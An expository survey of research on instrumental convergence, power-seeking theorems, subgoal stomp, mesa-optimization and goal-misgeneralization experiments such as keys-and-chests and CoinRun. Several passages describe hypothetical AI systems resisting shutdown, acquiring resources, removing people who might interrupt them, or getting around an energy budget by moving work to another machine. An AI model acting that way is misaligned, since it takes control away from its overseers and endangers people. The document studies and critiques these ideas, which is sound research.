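The bias towards general operations doesn't require any error in the credit rule. A program that calculates correctly may still spend a large part of its time on getting faster. Suppose it has $T$ hours and produces one unit of work per hour. It can first spend $s$ hours improving itself, which raises its speed from 1 to $1+0.05s$. It then works for the remaining $T-s$ hours, so its output is

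$$(T-s)(1+0.05s).$$

This too is an illustration and not a model of any real system. To find the best $s$, we can compare the cost of one more hour of improvement with its benefit. The cost is an hour of work at the current speed, $1+0.05s$. The benefit is a gain of 0.05 units in each remaining hour, or $0.05(T-s)$. The two are equal when

$$s=\frac{T}{2}-10.$$

| Hours available | Best time to spend on speed | Output | Output without investment |
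|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | 0 | same as without | $T$ |
| 100 | 40 | 180 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 490 | 13,005 | 1,000 |

With 1,000 hours, the best plan produces nothing for the first 490. Someone who judged the program by its output after 400 hours would conclude that it had abandoned its task.

Without an end time, there is no best $s$. However much the program has already invested in improving itself, investing a little more would eventually produce more output, so a program that always picks the option with the higher long-run output will keep improving itself and never start work. The arithmetic is correct at every step, but the goal is flawed because it doesn't specify when the output is wanted.

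The result also depends on each hour of investment being as productive as the last. If speed could never exceed 3, the program would stop investing after 40 hours whether it had 100 hours or 1,000. Real improvements usually run into limits, so a long or open-ended task need not lead to endless preparation.

A risk of interruption has a similar effect. Suppose there is no deadline, but each hour carries a 1% chance that somebody shuts the program down for good. The best plan is to invest for about 80 hours, which gives an expected output of about 220 units. If the program could halve the risk, the best plan would be to invest for about 180 hours, and the expected output would rise to about 810 units. Under these assumptions, avoiding shutdown would be worth more than most direct work, even though the program would have no interest in its own survival as such.

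### Searches that manage their own operation

In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what a much more capable search might do. He is discussing *tool AI*, a proposal to build advanced systems that answer questions without acting on goals of their own. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had defended the idea in 2012 with the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the decision to the driver.

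Bostrom worries that a powerful tool would still have to search for its answers. A sophisticated enough search might plan its own operation, including what to explore first, what data to gather and how to use its computers. It would need some way to compare such plans, perhaps by how likely each is to produce a solution in the time allowed. A plan that starts by acquiring more computers could then score well, as could one that gets rid of people who might interrupt the search, even though the user asked only for an answer and nobody gave the system a goal of gaining resources.

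For Bostrom's outcome, a search must be able to generate a plan to get resources, predict that the resources would help, and carry out the plan. Managing itself is not enough. PRODIGY did that in a small way when it measured its rules and deleted those that took too much computation, but it could only keep or drop a rule, so it could not have generated a plan to obtain a second computer. A route planner confined to its map meets none of the three conditions. An agent that can run commands and rent computers has at least the means to carry out such a plan.

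Karnofsky's distinction between calculating an answer and acting on it doesn't fully answer the argument, because calculation uses time, memory and electricity. If the program can affect how much of these it has, it can act before it displays an answer. Defenders of tool AI can reply that designers should set a fixed budget. For example, they could request the best solution the system can find with a certain amount of energy, after which it has to stop. In the investment example, a program given 20 hours or less has no reason to improve itself.

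A fixed budget seems a good answer as long as something outside the search enforces it. If the limit is only written in the program's instructions, much depends on the wording. For example, a plan could get around a limit on one machine's energy use by moving the work to another machine. Bostrom's argument therefore shows how a resource-seeking plan could score well, but not how often a search would produce one. The power-seeking theorems address part of that question by describing how many possible goals favour keeping options open.

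### When investment becomes drift

General investment is often the right way to reach a particular goal. A mathematician who spends a year learning a new technique may still be working towards her theorem, and the program with 100 hours would produce 80 fewer units if it started production immediately. A preference for operations with many uses is also not in itself a sign of drift, because operations that help with most subproblems are a sensible choice when it isn't yet known which subproblems matter.

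Investment becomes drift when the search keeps choosing it although direct work would do more for the stated goal, and correct information about this would not change the choice. In the example with 100 hours, the best time to switch to direct work is hour 40. At that point, one more hour of improvement gives up 3 units of work and adds 0.05 units to each of the remaining 60 hours, which also totals 3 units. After that, every hour of improvement reduces the final output. By hour 80 the program has lost the whole benefit of investing, because 20 hours of work at speed 5 produce the same 100 units as working directly from the start.

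The condition about information separates drift from an ordinary mistake. A program might keep trying to speed itself up until hour 60 because it overestimates how much faster it will get. If it stops when someone corrects the estimate, it was still working toward the goal. If it accepts the correction and continues anyway, its choices now depend on something else, perhaps a credit rule that rewards gains in speed. A subgoal can lose its link to the main goal in other ways, but this one requires only a reward for general improvement that doesn't depend on the time left.

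For the first 40 hours, a program that is improving itself to produce more later behaves the same as one that will never stop improving itself. Changing the deadline can reveal the difference. Suppose that after 30 hours the program is told it has 50 hours in total, not 100. Its speed is 2.5, so another hour of improvement would lose 2.5 units of output and gain about 1. A program that pursues the stated goal will start work at once and produce 50 units. One that keeps improving itself until hour 40, as originally planned, will produce only 30.

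## Are some subgoals useful for almost any goal?

Extra speed helps a program whether it plans routes or proves theorems. If some subgoals help with nearly every goal, we could predict part of a capable program's behaviour without knowing its goal. Several researchers have claimed that such subgoals exist, and some have tried to prove it.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) expects sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to share certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". Such systems will model and improve themselves, make their goals explicit, and behave increasingly like the rational agents of economics. They will guard their goals and their way of measuring success against interference. They will also protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

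*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short lecture, illustrates the reasoning with a chess-playing robot. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more chess. That is a very bad result by the robot's own standard, so it will try to prevent being turned off. It also has a strong reason to rewrite its code, because a faster algorithm would improve every later game. But it has a reason to be careful, since a rewrite that changed its goal could spoil those games. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal. None of this reasoning depends on chess, and it would also apply to a robot that proves theorems.

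Omohundro has a separate argument for economic rationality. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles, using up time and fuel without being better off by their own standards. He expects that a system that can examine its own design will remove such weaknesses even before anyone exploits them, if doing so doesn't take too many resources.

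In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned the idea into the *instrumental convergence thesis*. He argues that achieving certain subgoals would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology, and resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, though doing so helps with many goals.

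Bostrom attaches conditions to most of these. An agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence itself. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its brain, which it then needs less. Acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for an agent with poor technology or equally powerful competitors. His strongest claims concern a superintelligence without rivals, which could acquire resources easily. Even if its goal were to make 32 paperclips, it could use more resources to recount them, and would do so as long as it didn't have to give up anything it cared about.

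He also applies the argument about keeping goals only to final goals, because an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more. On this account, an agent gathers resources because they serve its goal, and it stops when they no longer do. So the thesis might explain why many different programs adopt the same subgoals, but it doesn't explain why a program would keep a subgoal that no longer serves its goal.

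### A model with regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a model in which they could prove when an agent will take resources. The model's world is divided into separate regions. At each step the agent chooses an action for every region, and actions can consume or produce resources. The agent's utility is the sum of one score per region and depends only on the world's final state. The agent always finds the best feasible plan.

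Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, so its score there is the same whatever happens, and it could extract resources from the region by a plan that returns all the resources it uses. If that plan is compatible with some optimal plan for the other regions, then at least one optimal plan extracts resources from the region. If those resources also allow a better result elsewhere than is possible without them, then every optimal plan extracts resources from the region. Every optimal plan still does this if the agent cares somewhat about the region, provided the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

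Their example is the Bit Universe, in which each region holds a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. Suppose it starts with no energy and wants as many 1s as possible in a region containing 000. It doesn't care about a second region containing 101. If it leaves the second region alone, it has to burn one of the 0s to flip another, and it ends up with a single 1. If it burns the three bits in the second region, it has enough energy to flip all three 0s and get 111.

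Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer two objections. The first is that resources are so abundant that a powerful system would leave people alone. They reply that abundance elsewhere doesn't protect a region if the system would still gain more by taking the region's resources than it would use up in taking them. The second objection is that trade and cooperation are useful for many goals too. In the model, an agent trades as long as trade gets it more than force would, and they doubt that trade would get more for a machine much more powerful than humanity.

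They acknowledge that the proofs are not difficult, so the results depend heavily on the assumptions. Real programs rely on heuristics and may never find the plan that a perfect agent would follow. The agent also stands outside its world, so the model can represent self-preservation only crudely. Delay carries no penalty, because only the final state counts. An agent in this model never faces a deadline like the one in the previous section's investment example, where a program with 20 hours or less had no reason to improve itself.

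### The smallest case

In the Bit Universe we know what the agent wants. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked instead what is best for most of the goals an agent could have. They used a *Markov decision process*, a model in which each state has a reward and the agent's action determines the probabilities of the next state. Their model has finitely many states and actions, and the agent always knows its current state. The agent follows an *optimal policy*, a rule for acting that earns the most reward possible. A discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 determines how much later rewards count.

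Suppose an agent can take one of two actions. The first leads to the end state A. The second leads to a junction where the agent can choose between end states B and C. Only the reward of the end state matters, and we draw the three rewards independently from one continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. Each end state is then equally likely to have the highest reward. The second action is best whenever that state is B or C:

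$$P(\max(R_B,R_C)>R_A)=\frac{2}{3}.$$

If the second action led to $n$ end states instead of two, the probability would be $n/(n+1)$, or 90% for nine.

Instead of drawing rewards at random, Turner and colleagues take a reward function, rearrange which states get which rewards, and count how many of the rearrangements favour each action. Any three different rewards, say 1, 5 and 9, can be assigned to A, B and C in six ways. The 9 goes to A in two of these and to B or C in the other four, so four of the six favour the second action. In their theorems, "most" means most rearrangements of a reward function.

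The first main theorem compares two actions. It applies when the states can be relabelled so that whatever the agent could do after the first action, it could also do after the second, and when no third action leads to the same states. Then, for any reward function and any discount rate, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards among the states favour the second action as favour the first. If the second action also adds an option that is strictly best for some goal, more rearrangements favour the second action for at least some reward functions.

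Few environments have such symmetry, so another theorem deals only with agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time. Rewards along the way don't affect that average, so only the states or cycles of states in which an agent could end up matter. We can represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave. If the agent could instead settle in several other states, most ways of rearranging the rewards make one of those better than shutdown, and the agent has to avoid shutdown to reach it. In the video game Pac-Man, dying at once leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although most have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

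### Power and detours

Turner and colleagues also define a measure called POWER, which is how well an agent could do from a state, averaged over a distribution of goals:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent can collect from state $s$ if its reward function is $R$, with later rewards discounted. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for starting in $s$, which the agent can't control. The fraction in front converts the total to an average per step. Empowerment, by contrast, doesn't depend on rewards.

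If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the POWER of end state A is 1/2, the average of one draw. The POWER of the junction is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. The second value equals the probability in the smallest case because a uniform draw falls below any level $m$ with probability $m$. For other distributions the POWER changes, but the probability remains 2/3.

Most goals can favour an action that leads to less POWER. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while the other leads to a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. A road map can produce the same numbers. Suppose the north road leads to a junction serving three towns, and the east road leads more quickly to a junction serving only two of them. The north road keeps more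 options open, but it is a detour for anyone heading to either of those two towns. Turner had also claimed that agents tend to seek states that give them more control over the future. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, he softened this claim, saying that his results did not quite show it and that one of the relationships he had proved was "a bit tautological".

### Programs that are not optimal

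Real programs rarely find optimal policies, so Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker condition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). A program is *retargetable* from A to B if changing one of its parameters can turn a choice of A into a choice of B. One of their example programs takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. It is retargetable even though it doesn't optimise anything, because changing the 1 to any of the other five numbers switches its choice to B. A program that returns A for every number is not retargetable.

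If B is a larger set of outcomes and the program is retargetable in the right way, most parameter settings lead to outcomes in B. The parameter could be a reward function, but for a theorem prover the obvious choice is the theorem, which is what the swap test changes. If a prover ignores the theorem, changing the theorem can't retarget it. Such a prover may still favor some outcomes because of its generator or its credit rule, but counting over theorems won't reveal this.

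### How strong is the bias?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, separates the two parts of Bostrom's thesis. He writes that being a billionaire would help him with his goals, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Something can therefore be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to bring you milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk.

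The smallest case shows how much a cost can matter. Suppose rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, and the second action costs $c$. The probability that it is still best is

$$\frac{2}{3}-c+\frac{c^3}{3},$$

which falls to one half at a cost of about 0.17. With nine end states after the second action, the cost has to reach about 0.4 before the odds are even. So the theorem's conclusion can survive a substantial cost if the extra options are numerous. Some people expect costs to be low for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this already assumes something about its desires.

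Gallow then draws an agent's desires at random and asks which choices the agent would favour. The desires for different outcomes are independent, have the same average, and are as likely to be above it as below it by any given amount. In a single choice between two actions, each action is equally likely to be the better one, whether or not it involves gaining resources. With more actions or several stages, he finds biases towards keeping one's desires, towards having more choices later, and, assuming the desires are also normally distributed, towards actions whose results are more certain.

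The bias towards keeping desires works much like the smallest case. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between $a$ and $b$, or change them so that it will choose $a$. Two of the three possible outcomes require it to keep its desires. If the values it assigns to the three outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, keeping its desires is best with probability two-thirds. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, disputes the general conclusion and argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

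A bias towards more choices is also different from a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. More of its possible plans start with roulette, so random desires can favour the risk of death. In Pac-Man, dying ends the choices, so the same bias favours survival. The mathematics is compatible with both examples, but neither shows which kind of choice a real system would face more often. Turner and colleagues expect choices with irreversible results to be reasonably common.

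Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis contains "grains of truth" but is mostly false. He also warns that a choice can be more likely than another without being likely. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are not likely to pick either. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the case for AI disempowering humanity needs a strong version of the convergence thesis, and that none of the leading defences of the thesis establishes one.

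The dispute is partly about what "helps" means. The first part of Bostrom's thesis requires only that something increase the chances of success, and even buying one lottery ticket increases the chance of becoming rich. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the thesis needs an account of what promoting a goal means. Sharadin examines accounts based on probability and on fit, and doubts that they support the thesis's conclusions about danger.

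Turner and colleagues share some of the critics' caution. They note that their counting gives every rearrangement equal weight, although people may be more likely to specify some reward functions than others. Designers usually try to specify a good one. Even so, they think it may be hard to find reward functions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking, and they expect their main conclusions to extend beyond optimal policies in finite models. They had not proved this, though the work on retargetable programs has since supplied part of the argument.

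### From many goals to one search

The proportion of goals for which a subgoal is useful depends on the order in which the goals are listed. One contributor to *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* compared claims about this proportion to the claim that half the integers are even. If we list two odd numbers before each even one, every positive integer still appears, but only about a third of any long stretch of the list is even. The contributor suggested listing goals in order of increasing complexity.

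The smallest case has the same weakness. If B and C are the same mug in two colours, and the agent doesn't care about colour, their rewards are equal and the second action is best only half the time. Splitting one outcome into many that differ only in irrelevant details doesn't give an agent more reason to seek it. Anyone applying the theorems therefore has to decide which differences between outcomes a goal could depend on.

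Even with an agreed list of goals, the theorems describe a collection of agents with different goals. In a forum exchange about Turner's work, one participant observed that this is weaker than showing that a given agent will probably seek power. Jannes Elstner agreed about Turner's work but thought that work by V. Krakovna came closer to showing this. Turner and colleagues write that their results apply to individual reward functions, but they count the rearrangements of a function, and the original may be among the minority that don't favor seeking power.

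A search without a goal is different again, because it isn't a random draw from the set of goals. The choice between A on one side and B or C on the other shows how much depends on what takes the goal's place:

| How the program chooses | How often it takes the action leading to B or C |
|---|---|
| Blank utility function | depends on how its code breaks ties |
| Picks one of the two actions at random | 1/2 |
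| Picks one of the three complete plans at random | 2/3 |
| Has a randomly drawn goal and knows it | 2/3 |
| Will learn its randomly drawn goal after the first step | always |

A blank utility function gives A, B and C the same reward, so rearranging the rewards never favours one action over the other. We can justify a probability of two-thirds if the program has a goal we don't know, but not if it has no goal.

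A program that picks complete plans at random also takes the second action two-thirds of the time, but only because its generator produces two plans that start that way. Making C worthless would not change how often it takes that action, whereas a program with a goal would then take it only when B ranked above A under that goal.

The program that will learn its goal later has the best reason to keep its options open. With uniform rewards, its expected reward is 2/3 from the second action and 1/2 from the first, so it always takes the second. But this program already has a goal, which is to do well at whatever task it eventually gets. AM had no such goal, and its formula gave no credit for being ready for other tasks. To predict that a search without a stated goal will gather resources, we would need to show that its rules reward preparation or that its generator mostly produces plans that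 involve preparation.

A language model might also ask for more access or computer time because its training text describes people doing so, whether or not that helps with the task. A tester could distinguish this from instrumental reasoning by offering the same resources on some tasks where they help and others where they are useless. A model that reasons from its goal should accept them mainly when they help, while one that imitates its training text may accept them in both cases.

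Counting how many goals a subgoal helps with is easier to justify for subproblems. A program working on a hard task faces a long series of different small goals, so its designers can record how often more memory or information helped instead of assuming that every possible goal is equally likely. If more memory helped with 80 of 100 subproblems, that is good evidence for freeing memory early on the next one, if it is similar. But a program that stores only the rule "free memory first" has no record of why the rule worked.

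## How does a subgoal replace the goal it served?

A program that has stored only the rule "free memory first" will keep freeing memory after it moves to a computer with plenty of it. People rarely do this with plans they made themselves. As *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* observes, they usually don't drive to the supermarket if they know the chocolate is gone. They remember what the trip was for, so they cancel it. A program also needs a way to keep track of what a subgoal is for, and it can end up without one in several ways.

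### Subgoal stomp and goal displacement

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) calls it *subgoal stomp* when a subgoal overrides the goal it serves. In his example, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. To get more computing power, the AI converts all the matter in the solar system into computers, killing everyone, including the person who asked.

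Yudkowsky saw two obvious ways for this to happen. The AI might work out how more computers would help with the proof but not look far enough ahead to see what building them would do to people. Or the designer might have made the proof the AI's final goal, despite wanting it only as a means to something else and never if it meant killing everyone.

*Subgoal Stomp*, a wiki page on the same idea, keeps the designer's mistake as a cause but replaces shortsightedness with a bug that turns a subgoal into a final goal. A shortsighted AI would drop its plan if someone showed it the consequences, but an AI with the bug would carry on because those consequences no longer count against the plan.

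The wiki compares the bug to a person who sets out to get rich in order to live well but, after years of hard work, cares only about money. The more common name for this is *goal displacement*, which the sociologist Robert Merton described in bureaucracies in 1940. Officials learn to follow rules because the rules serve a purpose, and later follow them even when doing so defeats that purpose.

Another of the wiki's examples really shows a misstated goal. A manager who wants better software pays her staff a bonus for every bug they find and fix, so they work together to produce bugs that are easy to find and fix. The staff are doing exactly what the bonus rewards, so they haven't lost sight of anything.

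Yudkowsky thought shortsightedness was manageable. A simple check, such as how many grams of matter a plan would affect, could prompt the AI to think harder about consequences. He also argued that an AI clever enough to convert the solar system would be clever enough to notice the harm, and that its designers would see many smaller mistakes in the laboratory first. These arguments are reasonable for an AI with the right final goal, but less reassuring for one whose goal has already changed, since greater foresight would only make it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

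### Why a subsystem can't carry the whole goal

Demski and Garrabrant trace conflicts inside a system to subgoals, pointers and search. In their house-building example, a subsystem that cares only about stairs causes trouble. The obvious remedy, making it care about the whole house, requires a lot of resources, as some arithmetic shows.

Suppose a house has ten parts, and each part has ten possible designs. There are ten billion possible houses, but a builder that handles each part separately has only 100 designs to consider. The saving comes entirely from ignoring the other nine parts while choosing each one. If the stairs subsystem judged each staircase by the best house that could contain it, it would face a billion designs for the rest of the house for each of its ten staircases, which is all ten billion houses again.

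A compromise is to send the subsystem a short summary of what the rest of the house needs. Say a spiral staircase costs $6,000 and takes up 2 square metres, while a straight one costs $3,000 and takes up 5. If the builder sets the subsystem to count each square metre as $1,500, the spiral comes to $9,000 and the straight staircase to $10,500, so it picks the spiral without any information about kitchens or bedrooms. But if the client then buys the plot next door and space becomes worth only $500 a square metre, the totals are $7,000 and $5,500. A subsystem that still uses the old price will pick the spiral, which is now the wrong staircase, even though its calculation contains no error.

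Such a price refers indirectly to the main goal, which raises the problem that Demski and Garrabrant discuss under *pointers*. They ask how to get a subsystem to do a task, as opposed to convincing the wider system that it is doing the task, without passing along the entire goal. If the subsystem supplies its own figure for floor area, it can improve its score by understating the figure. Goodhart's law applies here as it does to any proxy, and a rule in Lenat's Eurisko earned credit in much this way. A subsystem can exploit the gap between reported and actual floor area only if it selects its reports for their effect on the score, which a routine that measures the drawing and prints the result does not do.

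The damage also depends on what the subsystem can do. If it can only return a drawing, the worst result is a bad drawing, but if it can hire builders and spend the budget, it might keep building stairs until the money runs out. Demski and Garrabrant suggest something similar when they write that the obvious precaution is to search over ways of making stairs without creating anything that cares about stairs.

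### Subgoals that outlive their purpose

The outdated price is an example of a general problem. A program stores a subgoal to avoid working it out again, and then circumstances change. Yudkowsky lists out-of-date subgoals among the possible stomps and proposes that the AI verify the path from the final goal down to the subgoal.

Checking takes time, so a sensible program won't do it constantly. Suppose a subgoal loses its purpose at an unpredictable moment, after 1,000 hours on average, and each check takes 3 minutes, or 0.05 hours. If the program checks every $T$ hours, the checks take up $0.05/T$ of its time. When the purpose disappears between two checks, the program wastes about $T/2$ hours before it finds out. The share of time it loses is therefore roughly

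$$\frac{0.05}{T}+\frac{T}{2000},$$

which is smallest at $T=10$, where the loss is 1%. Even with the best schedule, the program will occasionally spend several hours on a dead subgoal. Catching it in the act doesn't show that the subgoal has replaced the goal for good. One has to see whether it stops after the next check. A program that never checks gets 1,000 useful hours on average and wastes all the time after that.

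Yudkowsky suggests a method that takes less work for handling shortcuts that an AI has learned. The AI records which subgoal each shortcut came from, and when it drops the subgoal, it cancels the shortcuts too. This works as long as the records are kept. In a self-modifying search, they may seem useless because they take up memory and do nothing until the AI drops a subgoal, so a rule that deletes rarely used data could remove them.

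Shortcuts can also go wrong while the subgoal is still valid. Yudkowsky imagines a programmer who asks an AI for the time every evening between 6:22 and 6:53 for eight weeks. One day he asks at 7:13, and the AI answers "Six-thirteen", because it has formed the habit of starting with a six. Yudkowsky calls this *habituation* and expects an AI to guard against it, because the answer is a mistake by the AI's own standards. He makes an exception for habits that affect how the AI changes its own goals, since these might also change its standard for recognising a mistake.

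A subgoal can also outlast a goal that has been achieved. Yudkowsky considers an AI whose only goal can be achieved once and for all. Afterwards, the AI is like a program with a blank utility function, except that if it did not fully cancel its subgoals, it might pursue one still labeled "valid".

### Goals that a search finds by itself

At some point a designer can't split a problem any further and has to rely on trial and error. Demski and Garrabrant note that it is easier to write a program that searches for a good translation system than to write the system directly. If the space of candidates is rich enough, the winning candidate may itself be a program that searches for things that score well on some objective.

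Hubinger and colleagues, who analysed the problem at length in 2019, call the original search the *base optimizer* and the search it finds a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word that they use as the opposite of "meta". They call the task of matching the mesa-optimizer's objective to the base optimizer's *inner alignment*. If the base optimizer's objective is to make pizza, the mesa-optimizer's might be to knead dough. The usual comparison is biological evolution, which favours organisms that leave descendants. People care about food and love, which led to descendants in the past, but many now use contraception.

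There is reason to expect the inner objective to look like a subgoal. It has to help with the base objective on the cases that the base optimizer checks, or the base optimizer would select another candidate. It also has to be easier to pursue, since a mesa-optimizer that repeated the same search would save no computation. Demski and Garrabrant therefore expect inner objectives to resemble good heuristics. The stairs subsystem also had to ignore most of the house to make its problem easier, but its designer knew what it was ignoring.

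Testing alone can't rule out a bad inner objective. Demski and Garrabrant consider programs that should only ever print 1, where a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Some programs print 1s for a very long time before their first 0, and the longest such wait among programs of a given length grows with that length faster than any computable function. No formula can therefore give a sufficient testing time for every length. This result covers all possible programs, most of which no training method would produce, so it doesn't show how often trained systems contain such delayed failures.

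Yudkowsky was sceptical that an AI that was curious in order to be helpful would come to find curiosity more interesting than helping. He said people who raised this possibility were picturing a human mind, in which positive feedback strengthens whatever the person is thinking about. He argued that an AI would choose whatever best served its final goal, which feedback should not be able to alter. He did allow that the "strength" of a thought might make sense in a neural network. Many of today's learning systems are neural networks that feedback has shaped throughout, so his reply doesn't cover them.

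### Keys and chests

In the best-known experiment on this question, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on a video game. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network so that actions that led to reward become more likely. They were studying *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

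In one task, which Matthew Barnett had proposed in 2019, the agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. It picks up any key it touches. If it touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for keys. Langosco and colleagues trained it on mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it on mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

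In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen, leaving chests unopened. Langosco and colleagues describe its behaviour as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that keys were an easier goal to learn because rewards for chests were sparser.

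The number of chests an agent can open is the smaller of the number of keys and the number of chests. Mazes with three of one and six of the other show how the value of a key changes:

| | 3 keys, 6 chests (as in training) | 6 keys, 3 chests (as in the test) |
|---|---|---|
| Most chests the agent can open | 3 | 3 |
| Loss from removing one key | 1 chest | none |
| Loss from removing one chest | none | 1 chest |

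During training, each key let the agent open one more chest. In the test, spare keys were useless, but the agent behaved as if they were still useful, much as the stairs subsystem kept using the old value of floor space. No training maze had surplus keys, so nothing in the rewards trained the agent to stop collecting them once it had enough.

This is evidence that training can produce an agent that pursues a means as if it were the end. It isn't clear evidence of one goal replacing another over time, because the agent may never have pursued chests as a separate goal. It also doesn't show that the network contains an inner optimizer, as Langosco and colleagues acknowledge.

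A related experiment casts doubt on whether such an agent has a single goal. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. They then made the end wall passable. The *critic*, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates when the agent was beside the wall. But the *actor*, the part that picks the moves, continued through the wall in all 114 cases where the agent reached it. The actor had learned something like "move right" and the critic something like "be at the wall", and neither had learned to value the coin.

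Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels made the agent go for it much more reliably. Some ambiguities are harder to anticipate. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. Its training was consistent with pursuing either the colour or the shape, and it went for the gem 89% of the time.

Langosco and colleagues also formally define an agent as misgeneralizing its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and its path is more probable for an agent pursuing some goal than for a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid world, this measure gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a program that walked to the goal's old position, and about 0.07 to one that had memorised its moves and got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, so the diagnosis in keys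 and chests rests on the agent's behaviour.

### Newer work on misgeneralization

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also uses mazes with keys and chests, but chooses the training mazes differently. It compares the true goal, opening chests, with a proxy that also rewards collecting keys for their own sake. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two goals lead to similar behaviour. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the proxy usually favours long detours for keys, which delay opening the chests.

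*Regret* is the gap between the best possible score in a maze and the score the agent gets. Suppose one training maze in 1,000 has surplus keys, and the agent loses 40% of the available reward there by collecting keys. Its average reward falls by only about 0.04%, so training on the average does little to discourage key-collecting. A method that searches for the mazes with the highest regret will find the rare one and train the agent on it repeatedly. In the experiments this made agents more robust, but some still misgeneralized. The method must also be able to generate mazes that expose the difference between collecting keys and pursuing the true goal, and it requires a correct definition of the true reward.

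*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the broader question of whether we can predict an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar environments from how it was trained. It tests agents from over 100 training pipelines, each on more than 250 new environments. It also considers agents trained in several stages with different goals, a subject on which it reports comparatively little earlier work. Training in stages bears more directly on replacement than the original experiment does. One could reward an agent first for keys and later for chests, and see whether it keeps collecting keys when it is no longer rewarded for them.

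### Are subgoals safer than final goals?

*Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) argues that subgoals are less worrying than the final goals they serve, which is nearly the opposite of the view presented so far. It gives the example of a person who cares only about baking one chocolate cake. If the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done, that's fine. But if it melts while the baker is out getting cocoa powder, that's a problem, because the cake still needs the oven. Getting cocoa therefore comes with unstated constraints, such as not wrecking the oven or smashing the eggs, while baking the cake has no such constraints because it serves no further goal.

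The constraints grow when the future is uncertain. A chef whose final goal is a restaurant's long-term success doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so it makes sense not to waste ingredients or break tools that any dish might need. Other chefs use the same kitchen, so the leftover eggs should go where those chefs will look for them. Wentworth and Lorell think this resembles *corrigibility*. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or shut it down and doesn't work around them.

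Wentworth and Lorell also draw a different lesson from instrumental convergence. Clean plates, counter space and money help with almost every dish. Someone whose final goal is a single dish might seize them all, but a chef for whom the dish is a subgoal has reason to leave them available and to clean a counter when it's convenient. Wentworth and Lorell then propose dropping the final goal altogether. A mind with only subgoals of this kind would avoid obstructing the subgoals that most other goals depend on, so it would mostly stay out of people's way, whatever they wanted. They present this as a research idea and say that the constraints still need a precise definition.

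The argument gives good reason to doubt that subgoals naturally grow until they take over. A subgoal that undermines its goal has lost its constraints, or never had any. A planner that derives each errand from the goal of baking a cake will try to protect the oven without being told to. The agent in the maze isn't a counterexample, because it probably never derived "get keys" from "open chests".

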